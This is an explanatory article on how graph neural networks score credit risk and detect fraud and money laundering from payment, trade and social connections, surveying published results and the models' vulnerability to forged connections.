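# Graph Models for Credit Scoring and Fraud Detection, and Their Vulnerability to Forged Connections

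## How a graph model turns connections into a score

A graph model scores a person, firm or account partly by its recorded connections to others. Lenders use such models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default (fail to repay). Banks, insurers and payment firms use them to find fraud and money laundering, which is moving criminal proceeds through accounts to hide their origin. Conventional credit models work from a table with one row per applicant. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) describes the usual tools as transparent linear formulas and gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no questions. A graph model also uses the links between the rows. Other people help create those links, so someone may be able to change a score by adding connections, without changing the risk behind it.

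A shopkeeper applies for a small loan. The lender's table lists her income, her debts and a short repayment history, and from that row alone a conventional model puts her risk of default at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table doesn't record that she exchanges money every week with two other people. If both are behind on their own loans, all three may depend on the same failing trade, but if both repay on time, her short history may make her look riskier than she is. The lender can find out only by linking her row to theirs.

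A bank account might receive forty transfers in a week, each just under the amount that triggers a report to the authorities, and send nearly all of the money on to one recipient. Each transfer looks ordinary. The master's thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks* (Heijmans, 2026) describes two practices that may explain this pattern. Smurfing splits a large sum into many small transfers, and layering spreads money over intermediary accounts and gathers it again at a single destination. An analyst could add a column for the number of incoming transfers, but a column showing that all forty senders got their money from the same account the week before is much harder to write, because that means following the payments two steps back.

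### Nodes, edges and homophily

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In finance the nodes are usually people, firms or accounts, and an edge is a recorded link between two of them. Edges can have a direction, as a payment does. A multigraph can keep several edges between the same two nodes, one for each payment, each with its own amount and date. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tests its models on synthetic money-laundering data in which more than half of the account pairs with any payment between them have several. Those pairs account for more than 91% of all payments, and a graph with a single edge per pair would merge their individual records.

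Payments are the most obvious kind of edge. Shared devices and addresses also connect customers. The device is often a node itself, so two customers who log in from the same phone are two steps apart. *TRAVELFRAUDBENCH* (2026), a synthetic test set for fraud on travel platforms, uses this structure. Some lenders also record an applicant's contacts, either people the applicant lists or people whose numbers are on the applicant's phone. A guarantee connects a borrower to whoever has promised to pay if the borrower does not.

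*DefaultGNN* (2026) predicts corporate default from supply links, which join firms to their suppliers. Records of these links are often incomplete, so the model in *Credit Risk Analysis for SMEs Using Graph Neural Networks in Supply Chain* (2025) first infers missing supplier relationships between small firms, then predicts which firms will default on a loan. Some of its edges are therefore predictions themselves. Edges also differ in how easy they are to create. Naming a contact is free, but a payment ties up money until somebody returns it, and a guarantee brings a legal liability.

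Connections carry information about risk when connected nodes tend to be alike, a tendency known as homophily. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) measures it as the share of edges whose two ends have the same label:

$$\gamma_h = \frac{\text{number of edges joining nodes with the same label}}{\text{number of edges}}$$

A value near 1 means strong homophily, for instance defaulters linked mostly to defaulters and good payers to good payers. A value near 0 means the opposite, heterophily.

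The ratio can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges, of which 990 join two honest accounts and 10 join a fraudster to an honest account. The ratio is 0.99, yet no fraudster has a fraudulent neighbour. It helps to count the edges with fraud at both ends separately, as *TRAVELFRAUDBENCH* does. Many of its edge types have a homophily of exactly 1, while only 7% to 24% of the edges that involve users join fraud to fraud. The homophily is 1 because the program that generates the data lets members of a fraud ring share devices and internet addresses only with one another, so it does not show how real rings behave.

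Whether fraudsters cluster probably depends on whether they can form connections without the other side's consent. On social networks, many detection methods assume that fake accounts end up linked to each other because real users tend to reject them, according to the survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025). *A Label-Free Heterophily-Guided Approach for Unsupervised Graph Fraud Detection* (2025) instead starts from the observation that fraudsters link to normal users to hide among them. This camouflage is easier in a payment graph because a payment, unlike a friendship, usually does not need the other side's consent.

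### Message passing

A graph neural network (GNN) computes each node's score from the node's own data and the data of the nodes around it. Every node starts with a list of numbers that describe it, such as income and debts. The model then updates these numbers through a fixed number of rounds of message passing. In each round, it combines the current numbers of a node's neighbours into one summary and merges that summary with the node's own numbers to get new ones. All nodes update at once. After the last round, a formula turns each node's numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

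Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write the round in a general form that covers most such models:

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)},\, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the value of node $v$ after round $k$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $a_v^{(k)}$ is the summary of what they contribute. Each round is one layer of the network. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026), this differs from an ordinary neural network in two ways. The order of the neighbours does not affect the result, and the same update rule applies at every node, so one trained model can be used on a graph of any size.

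The simplest way to aggregate is to take the mean. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, include a version that averages a node's own value with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by learned weights and passes it through a fixed non-linear function. Leave out the weights and the function, and the shopkeeper's score takes one line. Her own risk is 0.8 and her two neighbours stand at 0.7 and 0.9:

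$$\frac{0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9}{3} = 0.8$$

If the lender rejects everyone who scores above 0.5, it rejects her. Both her own row and her connections suggest that she is a risk, but each low-risk neighbour added to the list would lower the average. A real model does this with dozens of numbers per node, and training sets the weight of each.

A sum, unlike a mean, reflects how many neighbours there are. The two neighbours' values add up to 1.6. If the shopkeeper had four neighbours, two at 0.7 and two at 0.9, the sum would double to 3.2 while their mean stayed at 0.8. Xu and colleagues prove that a sum can preserve exactly which values occur and how often, while a mean preserves only their proportions and a maximum preserves only which distinct values are present. For the account with forty incoming transfers, the number of transfers is much of the evidence, but a mean over forty similar senders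 looks the same as a mean over four.

How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Xu and colleagues tested the rules on whole Reddit discussion threads, giving every node the same starting value so that only the pattern of connections could help. On the two-class task, summing models reached about 92% accuracy and averaging models 50%, no better than guessing. The test deliberately excluded the kind of personal data that lenders have in abundance, and they note that averaging works well where node data are rich and varied. However, a later paper, *When Design Rules Break* (2026), tested one GNN design with each rule on 22 datasets, and the sum had the highest average accuracy on 13 of them, the maximum on 8 and the mean on 1.

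There are also weighted versions. The supply-chain model for small firms shrinks each neighbour's contribution according to how many connections the two firms have, so a wholesaler with hundreds of customers counts for less with each of them. Attention goes further and lets the model learn the weights. In the design of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, a small formula compares a node with each neighbour, and with itself, and returns a raw coefficient $e_{vu}$. A function called softmax then turns the coefficients into positive weights that add up to one:

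$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{w} \exp(e_{vw})}$$

Suppose the raw coefficients are 2 for the shopkeeper herself, 1 for the neighbour at 0.7 and 0 for the neighbour at 0.9. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and her score is 0.78. The model can thus learn to give less weight to an uninformative connection. The result is still an average, so before any further transformation it must lie between the lowest and highest of its inputs.

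None of these rules uses data about the payment itself. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula that can, because the message along an edge depends on data attached to the edge as well as on the two nodes. In a multigraph, each payment can then have its own message, with its own amount and date. The models of Heijmans and colleagues work this way. They also pass messages against the direction of payment, so that information about a recipient reaches the sender.

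### Neighbours of neighbours

One round reaches only direct neighbours. In a second round those neighbours bring along what they took in during the first. Suppose the shopkeeper's neighbour at 0.7 also deals with a third person, whose risk is 0.1 and whom she has never met, while the neighbour at 0.9 deals only with her. After the first round the shopkeeper stands at 0.8 as before. Her first neighbour now has the mean of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1, which is 0.53, and her second the mean of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.85. The second round gives her

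$$\frac{0.8 + 0.53 + 0.85}{3} \approx 0.73$$

Without the third person, who is two steps away, her score would have been 0.8 again, so that person changed it by 0.07. In general, a model with $k$ layers uses information from everything within $k$ steps.

The neighbourhood grows quickly with depth, and in a payment graph a few steps can reach a large part of all accounts. Designers therefore keep the network shallow and sample neighbours. Hamilton and colleagues used two layers and sampled at most 25 neighbours in one and 10 in the other. Heijmans and colleagues also used two layers to classify payments. They used six for a test that includes money moving in a circle of up to six accounts, because a shallow network is unlikely to trace that pattern.

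### Training and scoring

The weights in these formulas come from past cases. A lender labels former borrowers by whether they defaulted, and a bank labels accounts or payments by whether an investigation confirmed fraud. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, state the training objective for scoring nodes as

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i \in V_L} \ell\left(f_\theta(X, A)_i,\; y_i\right)$$

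where $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $X$ holds the nodes' own data, $A$ records which nodes are connected, $y_i$ is the known outcome and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty for being wrong. With the common choice, cross-entropy, a score of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the borrower did default and 1.61 if the borrower repaid. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the total.

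The labels also have gaps. A lender never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, and undetected fraud appears in the data as legitimate activity.

Once trained, the model can score accounts that did not exist during training. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, call this the inductive setting. In the transductive setting, the accounts to be scored are already in the graph during training and only their labels are missing. Banks need inductive scoring because new customers arrive every day. Heijmans and colleagues imitate it by training on earlier payments and testing on later ones. Inductive scoring also allows an account's score to change whenever the connections around it change, without retraining.

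### Measuring success when fraud is rare

The simplest measure of a model's performance is the misclassification rate, the share of cases it puts on the wrong side of the cut-off. Accuracy is the share it classifies correctly. Neither is very informative when fraud is rare. In the four synthetic payment datasets that Heijmans and colleagues describe, between 0.05% and 0.11% of payments are illicit, so a program that flags nothing is at least 99.89% accurate. Rarity also distorts training, because a model can keep its total loss low while missing most fraud. Heijmans and colleagues counter this by giving illicit payments seven times the weight of other payments in the loss.

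Two other measures, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC, show how well a model ranks cases, without fixing a cut-off. ROC-AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of fraud caught against the share of honest cases wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraud, against recall, the share of fraud caught.

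The difference is large in practice. If 1,000 of a million payments are illicit, a detector that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones does very well on the ROC curve. But it also flags 9,990 honest payments, so investigators have to read every alert when fewer than one in twelve is genuine. PR-AUC reflects that burden. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the fraud rate, here 0.001, so PR-AUC values from datasets with different fraud rates cannot be compared.

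### The vocabulary of attacks

A forged connection is an edge that someone creates mainly to change a model's output. It can be a false record or a real payment made for that purpose. As an illustration, Jin and colleagues describe fraudsters who fake links to several high-credit customers in a credit scoring system, but they cite no recorded case. An attacker's budget is the largest number of edges or nodes the attacker may change or add. Studies often state the budget as a percentage, so its size depends on which total they use. In one of the datasets of Heijmans and colleagues, 10% of the illicit payments under test is about 160 payments, while 10% of all payments under test is roughly 86,000.

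An evasion attack changes the data that a trained model scores, while a poisoning attack changes the data used to train it. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, while a black-box attacker does not and may prepare the attack on a surrogate, a substitute model built to behave like the real one. Between these two, Jin and colleagues place a grey-box attacker, who lacks the weights but has the training labels and can use them to train a surrogate. In node injection, the attacker adds new accounts with their own edges and leaves existing accounts unchanged.

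## What lenders' records show about scoring credit from connections

A lender already holds a row of data on most applicants, so a graph model is worth having only if it ranks borrowers better than a good model that uses only that data. Researchers have tested this on real loans, using edges based on transfers between bank clients, trade between firms, common owners, and friendships on a lending website. Connections usually improved the rankings, but by widely varying amounts, and some of the connections that were easiest to form misled lenders.

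### Payments between bank clients

*EWS-GCN* (Sukharev, Shumovskaia and colleagues, 2020) uses card records from a large European bank. Several of the researchers worked at Sberbank, the Russian bank. The graph has about 100 million clients as nodes and about 10 billion edges, each joining two clients who have transferred money to each other. To score an applicant, the model uses the part of the graph within two edges of them. A default means several missed payments in a row within six months of the application. The researchers trained the model on 500,000 loan applications and tested it on 50,000 from other clients, with a three-month gap between the two periods.

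The best model of the applicant's own transactions, a neural network that reads them in order, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.8775, while the graph model reached 0.8926. This means the chance of ranking a random defaulter as safer than a random good payer fell from 12.3% to 10.7%. Gradient-boosted trees improved from 0.8638 to 0.8830 when the researchers added about 500 hand-built columns describing the client's position in the transfer graph, so a lender can probably get part of the benefit without a graph neural network. All of these models used transaction data, and the gain might be smaller over a model that uses a full credit file with income, debts and repayment history.

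The model's attention weights depend only on the transfers between two clients, not on the clients' own data. Sukharev and colleagues reason that the transfers hold most of the information about how alike two clients are. The model can give a neighbour a weight of zero if the transfer history is uninformative. The payments clients choose to make therefore influence whose risk counts towards their own scores. Shumovskaia, Fedyanin and colleagues, much the same team, had earlier trained a model to predict new links between clients and found that it improved credit scoring too (*Linking Bank Clients using Graph Neural Networks Powered by Rich Transactional Data*, 2020).

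### Trade and ownership links between firms

Small firms often publish no accounts, so lenders have less information about them. In *Financial Risk Analysis for SMEs with Graph-based Supply Chain Mining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used data from Ant, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay. They first predicted which firms supply which, using a graph of 23.4 million firms, owners and consumers. They then used a second graph, of 8.6 million firms and 21.1 million of these predicted supply links, to score loans. The graph model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.701, compared with 0.574 for boosted trees that used only a firm's own data.

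That is a big improvement, but the starting score of 0.574 was close to guessing because Ant knew little about the firms themselves. It had revenue data for only 53.9% of firms, but for 97.7% it had revenue data on either the firm or a direct supplier or customer. Firms with many partners also defaulted less often. The default rate was about 30% of the average for firms with more than ten customers, and about 35% for firms with more than ten suppliers. A model trained on such records may learn to give better scores to firms with more customers, which would reward a firm for inventing some. *Credit Risk Analysis for SMEs Using Graph Neural Networks in Supply Chain* reports matching dataset sizes and the same headline scores, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

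In *Heterogeneous Information Network based Default Analysis on Banking Micro and Small Enterprise*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2022) studied 293,000 small firms that had just taken their first loan from a major Chinese commercial bank. They trained their model on loans from the first half of 2020 and tested it on loans from the second half. Their graph contains 3.2 million companies, 3.1 million people and 447 industries. It links two companies if money has passed between them, one owns shares in the other, the same person controls both, or they belong to the same or related industries. The graph model achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.740, compared with 0.708 for boosted trees.

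All three kinds of link contributed to that gain. Removing any one of them (transfers, industry links or ownership links) lowered the score to between 0.726 and 0.729, erasing 35% to 44% of the improvement. Ownership links mattered slightly more than the others and are presumably also harder to fake than transfers. One likely reason neighbours help, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that they fill gaps in a firm's data. On average, a firm lacked 55% of the data the bank wanted on its business performance, but only 22% once they counted the data of companies linked to it by transfers.

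*DefaultGNN* draws on six years of Korean electronic tax invoices. In 2021 the graph had 985,320 firms and 54.8 million edges, and 0.79% of the firms defaulted within the following year. The researchers report an accuracy ratio, a common measure in credit risk, which is a rescaled ROC-AUC:

$$\text{AR} = 2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$$

Converted from accuracy ratios to ROC-AUC, the 2021 scores were 0.707 for the best model without a graph and 0.792 for the graph model. Hand-built columns hardly helped here, unlike at the European bank. Adding the number of a firm's partners that had defaulted to a logistic regression raised its accuracy ratio only from 0.409 to 0.412.

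The Korean model also uses the size of each trading relationship. Each edge has a share $w$, the part of a firm's monthly sales or purchases that one partner accounts for. Without these shares, the ROC-AUC dropped from 0.792 to 0.768. The model rescales them before use:

$$w' = \frac{\log(1 + 50w)}{\log 51}$$

The formula keeps a few huge contracts from outweighing all the others, but it also increases the relative weight of small ones. A partner with 50% of a firm's sales gets a weight of 0.83, and a partner with 1% gets 0.10. Before the model's later steps, a token invoice would count for about ten times its share of trade. The researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit this.

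| Study | Connections | Default means | Cases tested | ROC-AUC without connections | ROC-AUC with connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sukharev and colleagues | Transfers between bank clients | Several missed payments in a row | 50,000 | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| Yang and colleagues | Predicted supply links | Over 30 days late | 307,000 | 0.574 | 0.701 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Transfers, ownership, industry | Over 7 days late | 135,000 | 0.708 | 0.740 |
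| *DefaultGNN*, 2021 | Sales between firms | Recorded credit event within a year | about 197,000 | 0.707 | 0.792 |

All four results come from past data. The gain is largest at Ant, where a firm's own data predicted almost nothing, and smallest at the bank that had access to every client's card history. This fits the idea that data on neighbours mostly makes up for missing records, although the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure of this. The Korean figures in the table come from an easier test than the others, because the researchers trained and tested on different firms in the same year. The graph model still beat boosted trees in a separate test, where they trained on earlier years and scored later ones.

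### Shared districts, employers and guarantors

Some edges record circumstances that borrowers share rather than dealings between them. *Evolution of Credit Risk Using a Personalized Pagerank Algorithm for Multilayer Networks* (2020) builds a network from a large set of agricultural loans that had no obvious one, connecting each loan to its district in one layer and its product in another. Two farmers who grow the same crop are then two steps apart. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, scores a node by the links that lead to it, and the personalised version favours nodes close to chosen starting points. The scores followed more detailed trends than the default rate did and showed how similar districts and products can affect different borrowers together. Whether the scores improve prediction matters most to a lender, but the paper leaves that question to future work.

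There is even less evidence that shared employers help in scoring credit. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction*, which uses data from the consumer lender Home Credit, lists employers, addresses and devices among the links through which defaults may be correlated. According to the paper, the value of such links to a lender with a well-tuned conventional model has to be established case by case.

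More connections can be a bad sign when they are loan guarantees, because a firm tied into many guarantees may have to pay other firms' debts. In *Prediction defaults for networked-guarantee loans* (2017), the more central firms in a guarantee network had higher default rates. At Ant, firms with more trading partners had lower default rates, since a firm with many customers can survive the loss of one. A model therefore has to distinguish between types of edge, and someone adding connections to improve a score has to know which type will help.

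### Friendships on a lending website

Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to one another, let borrowers display friends and join groups, which lenders could see before bidding on a loan. Lin, Prabhala and Viswanathan (2009), in *Social Networks as Signaling Mechanisms*, analysed 205,132 loan requests from January 2007 to May 2008, of which 16,500 received full funding. They used a survival model instead of a GNN to estimate how each characteristic changes the risk of default at any point in the life of a loan, holding credit grade, debts and other known data constant. They counted a loan as in default once a payment was two months late.

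The number of friends a borrower had did not predict default. Having friends whom Prosper had verified as lenders was associated with a 9% lower risk of default, and having friends who bid on the loan and won a share of it was associated with a 21% lower risk. An unverified friend needed only a valid email address. Friends' contributions were small, with a median below 1% of the loan, so Lin and colleagues doubt that pressure from friends to repay explains much. They think it more likely that a friend's bid reveals something about the borrower that is missing from the credit file. The abstract of the later journal version, *Judging Borrowers by the Company They Keep*, associates friendships in general with lower default rates, but in the 2009 analysis the association depends heavily on the type of friend.

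Freedman and Jin (2014), in *The Information Value of Online Social Networks*, followed 25,008 Prosper loans through their full three years and were more sceptical. Group members paid interest rates 0.4 percentage points lower than other borrowers with similar records, yet in any given month they were 0.6 points more likely to be late or in default. Loans that a friend endorsed in writing without bidding were also repaid less well, while loans that a friend both endorsed and bid on were 4.1 points less likely to be late or in default. The two papers agree that a friend's support is informative only when the friend puts money into the loan.

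Even when a borrower's connections put money into a loan, that was not always a reliable sign that it would be repaid. Until September 2007, Prosper paid group leaders roughly $12 for each member's loan that was funded, and loans that a leader had both endorsed and bid on had worse repayment than loans without a leader's endorsement. Freedman and Jin also point out that two friends could bid on each other's loans with no real money changing hands. Each would then have a backer, though neither would have given up any money on balance.

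### Edges built from similarity

In *Graph neural networks for credit default prediction* (*Journal of Risk Model Validation*, 2026), Papalamprou and Terzis join each borrower to the $k$ others with the most similar financial and demographic data, without using any recorded relationships. They then train a graph attention network and GraphSAGE, the neighbour-sampling model of Hamilton and colleagues. After tuning and training on deliberately altered data, the graph models beat logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting on AUC and on F1, which combines precision and recall.

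An applicant can forge an edge in such a graph only by changing the data behind it, because payments and contacts don't create edges. If she understates her debts before the lender works out her neighbours, the false figure can both improve her own row and place her among safer borrowers. The graph also adds no facts about her relationships, so any gain in scoring must come from better use of the existing table.

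Papalamprou and Terzis tested robustness by changing the borrowers' data. One of their two methods, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input a small step in whichever direction increases the model's loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell\right)$$

Here $x$ is the borrower's data, $\varepsilon$ the size of the step and $\nabla_x \ell$ the rate at which the loss changes with each input. The other method, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and brings the result back into the allowed range whenever it goes outside. *Graph neural networks for credit default prediction* reports that attention models kept a larger share of their predictive power under these changes, and that training on altered data made the models more stable without reducing their performance on ordinary data. The attacks did not change the edges, so the results are evidence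 about false figures but provide little evidence about forged connections.

### From a score to a lending decision

How much a graph score matters depends on what the lender does with it. In the most direct arrangement, it becomes one input to another model. The researchers behind *DefaultGNN* tried this with Techfin Ratings, a licensed Korean credit rating agency that already had its own score. They fed both scores into a new logistic regression, which in general form is

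$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_{\text{agency}} + \beta_2 s_{\text{graph}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of default. A manipulated graph score can affect the decision only through $\beta_2$, so an agency that trusts its own score more is harder to fool this way. The paper does not give the value of $\beta_2$.

The researchers then simulated a lender that approves every firm below a set level of risk. Among 1,166,927 companies, the approval rate rose from 51.57% to 58.52%, or roughly 81,000 more companies, while the default rate among those approved stayed at 0.41%. Among 197,397 sole proprietors, the approval rate rose from 36.13% to 47.24%, or roughly 22,000 more, while the default rate fell from 0.14% to 0.11%. No lender acted on these approvals. The test data also overlap in time with the training data, since they start in 2018 and the graph model was trained on data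 from 2018 to 2020. The researchers call the test data unseen but do not explain how they kept them separate from the training data.

A lender could also use a graph score to set a borrower's credit limit or to decide which applications a person should read. The Korean simulation covers neither use, but its model would suit the second fairly well because the researchers can trace a prediction back to the trading relationships that contributed most to it. A loan officer could then ask for proof of those few relationships, which would be a sensible place to look for invented ones.

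Some lenders use supply-chain links. CKGSB's *banking on data*, a business-school case study, describes the "Goose System" of the Chinese online bank MYbank, which monitors transactions among large companies and the smaller businesses along their supply chains. The case study doesn't show how much these links improve the bank's decisions.

### What past loans cannot show

Rejected applicants can leave a large gap in lenders' records, because no one sees whether they would have repaid. In Freedman and Jin's data from Prosper, 91.5% of requests never became loans. The editor's letter in the Journal of Risk Model Validation lists this gap among the perennial problems of default prediction and mentions the claim that graph models can address it. A graph may help a lender guess the missing outcome from similar borrowers, but it cannot supply the outcome itself.

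The gap matters most where connections would change a decision. The shopkeeper scores 0.8 on her own data, above the lender's cut-off of 0.5, so she would be rejected. Averaging in two neighbours at 0.1 lowers her score to 0.33, and she gets the loan. But if the lender has always rejected people like her, it has no past cases to check the lower score against. Someone forging connections would aim for this kind of reversal.

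The Korean data partly avoid the problem, because the default records cover firms in the tax-invoice system whether or not a particular lender would have approved them. But the records cannot show how a firm would have coped with a new loan.

Most of this evidence also comes from people with an interest in the result. Sberbank staff wrote the study of client transfers. Techfin Ratings and its partner Douzone helped fund and write the Korean study, which used data from Douzone's invoice system. Yang and colleagues state that their sample does not represent any real business situation at Ant. Zhang and colleagues published their code, but an outsider would need the bank's client records to repeat the test. A lender whose graph model failed has little reason to report it, so the published gains are probably higher than a typical lender should expect.

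Accuracy measured on connections that nobody had a reason to forge may also fall once borrowers learn that connections count. Bank clients and Korean firms mostly paid one another for ordinary reasons, and probably few of them expected a credit model to use the payments. On Prosper, everyone could see that friends and groups helped a request, and the connections that were easiest to make predicted repayment poorly. The incentive to make connections may not be the whole explanation, since online friendships could be weak evidence anyway.

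### Judging people by their associates

Another objection is that scoring people by their connections can be unfair even when it is accurate. A person who always pays on time may be refused a loan because people she is connected to do not, and she can fix this only by cutting those connections. In a two-layer model, her score can also be affected by their connections, including people she has never met. If people with little money mostly deal with others who have little money, a graph model can spread disadvantage from one person to another.

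Human lenders can also misjudge borrowers by their associations. On Prosper, borrowers in religious groups were more likely to get funded and paid interest rates 0.7 to 2 percentage points lower, but Lin and colleagues found no lower risk of default among them. Some lenders may have preferred such borrowers for other reasons. Training a model on past approvals rather than repayment would teach it that preference.

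The usual defence of scoring credit from connections is that ignoring them can be worse for people without a credit history. An applicant with almost no data tends to be refused, and connections may be the only evidence in their favour. The first-time borrowers studied by Zhang and colleagues are close to this case, and the simulated rise in approvals for Korean sole proprietors also supports the argument. The evidence from Prosper is mixed. Among funded loans, borrowers with social ties tended to have lower credit grades, so the ties did seem to help people with weak records get loans. But most kinds of tie also went with worse repayment, so lenders bore part of the cost of that wider access.

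The strength of the objection depends largely on the type of connection. If a firm's largest customer goes bankrupt, the firm may never get paid, so the customer's risk is part of its own. *DefaultGNN* supports this with its finding that trade with a defaulted partner was a much stronger warning when it made up at least half of a firm's monthly volume. A friend's missed payments usually cost the borrower nothing and are at most a statistical hint about her, so the objection is much harder to answer in that case, regardless of whether the law lets lenders use such data.

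The reply also depends on how many firms the agency's own score would have approved but the combined score turned down, which the Korean simulation does not report. The 11-point rise in the approval rate is a net change, so it can hide such rejections. Without knowing how many there were, and whether the partners' defaults were the reason, we can't tell which firms lost out as access widened.

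## What payment records show about detecting fraud and money laundering

Connections are part of the crime in money laundering, whereas in credit scoring they mostly help the lender guess at facts missing from a borrower's file. A launderer has to move the money, and each move leaves a payment between two accounts. Banks, payment firms and online shops now use models that look for the patterns these payments form. Most published results are good, but simpler models with a few added facts about each account's neighbours often do as well as graph neural networks.

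### The shapes that laundering leaves

Laundering tends to produce a few recurring shapes that are hard to see one payment at a time, as van den Beukel and Rožanec note in *Tide* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial payment data. Each shape also has innocent lookalikes:

| Shape | Suspicious example | Innocent example |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-in | Thirty accounts each send €900 to one account within two days | Members pay a sports club's annual fee |
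| Fan-out | One account splits €27,000 among thirty new recipients | A firm pays wages |
| Cycle | A pays B, B pays C, and C pays A almost the same sum | Three friends settle shared bills |
| Scatter-gather | A pays ten accounts, and all ten pay B | A company pays ten employees who rent from the same landlord |
| Gather-scatter | Ten accounts pay A, and A pays ten others the same day | A travel club collects deposits and pays its hotels |

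A detector therefore also needs the amount and date of each payment. Suppose an account receives €9,000 from the same sender on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and passes on €26,500 on Thursday. If the graph keeps only one edge per pair of accounts, it records €27,000 in and €26,500 out. An account that paid out first and got its money back later would look the same. Dates also matter for detecting cycles, because the same money can travel from A to B to C and back only if the payments happen in that order. A multigraph preserves the order by keeping a separate, dated edge for each payment.

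A model that keeps the edges can still miss a laundering pattern if messages travel only in the direction of payment. In the scatter-gather example, B receives messages from ten accounts with information about whoever paid them, and one source that paid all ten can look the same as ten similar sources. If messages also travel from recipient to payer, the numbers describing A reflect its ten recipients, and later rounds pass this information on to B. Some models also number the payments at each account, which helps distinguish a second payment from a thirtieth.

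These additions matter a lot on the synthetic payment data that IBM published for research on laundering. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which backward messages and numbering raised a graph network's F1 on illicit payments from 28.7% to 57.2%. In the paper's own test on 5.1 million payments, of which 0.10% were illicit, a graph network with both additions, which also updated each payment's numbers in every round, reached a PR-AUC of 0.649. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, reached 0.385, and a graph network of similar size without the additions reached 0.342. The improved model also used a different loss function, so the additions may not account for all of the improvement.

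### When no bank sees the whole shape

If a launderer splits money across ten banks, each bank may see only one ordinary payment. Payment systems carry transfers between banks, so their data can show more of the scheme. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), owned by central banks, worked with the Bank of England to test whether data like this would help detect laundering. Their experiment, BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025), used an artificial version of British retail payments with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions over a year. The team added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten kinds, based on published reports and expert advice.

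In one study, eight artificial banks had full data on their own customers, while the payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two sides. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest. The banks alone caught 44% of the illicit accounts, and the payment system alone caught 39%. When the banks used the payment system's risk score as an extra input, they caught 49%. The team's reported 12% improvement is relative; the absolute gain was five percentage points. For three kinds of scheme absent from the training data, adding the score raised the share caught from 33% to 41%.

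The extra score helped most with gather-scatter, fan-in and fan-out schemes spread over many banks, and much less with schemes that used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash. The main comparison used XGBoost, and the best deep-learning model was a transformer built for tables, so Hertha is evidence for sharing a network-wide view but not for graph neural networks in particular. These systems also depend heavily on past cases. Models trained on labelled schemes found 39% of illicit accounts from payment-system data, while a model that only looked for unusual accounts found 6%.

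In the Hertha design, the payment system sends a risk score to the bank, which weighs the score against what it knows about the customer and decides whether to investigate. An alert does not block anything by itself. The bank reports confirmed suspicions to the authorities and tells the payment system how each case ended, so the model can learn from it. Banks that simply adopted the payment system's score did worse than banks that ignored it.

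The gains looked much larger in Project Aurora, an earlier BIS project. The BIS Innovation Hub concluded that institutions find laundering networks more effectively by analyzing data jointly than by each working separately. According to Fintech Nexus, joint methods detected 60% to 75% of the networks, compared with an average of under 25% for current approaches. The baseline may explain much of the difference from Hertha, where the banks working alone already had a strong machine-learning model.

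Privacy law makes this kind of sharing difficult with real customers' data. *Privacy-Preserving GNN Inference on Financial Transaction Graphs via Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) proposes that banks encrypt their payment data so that a central server can run a graph network on it without decrypting it. However, the server still holds the pattern of connections unencrypted.

### Finding mule accounts

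A money mule is a customer who receives criminal money and passes it on, sometimes without knowing where it came from. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system that OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses to find mules. The system uses boosted trees on 280 columns of data per customer, 47 of which describe the customer's network, for example how many connected customers the bank has already reported as suspicious. The researchers, who all work at OCBC, chose this approach partly because a single bank rarely has the full transaction graph.

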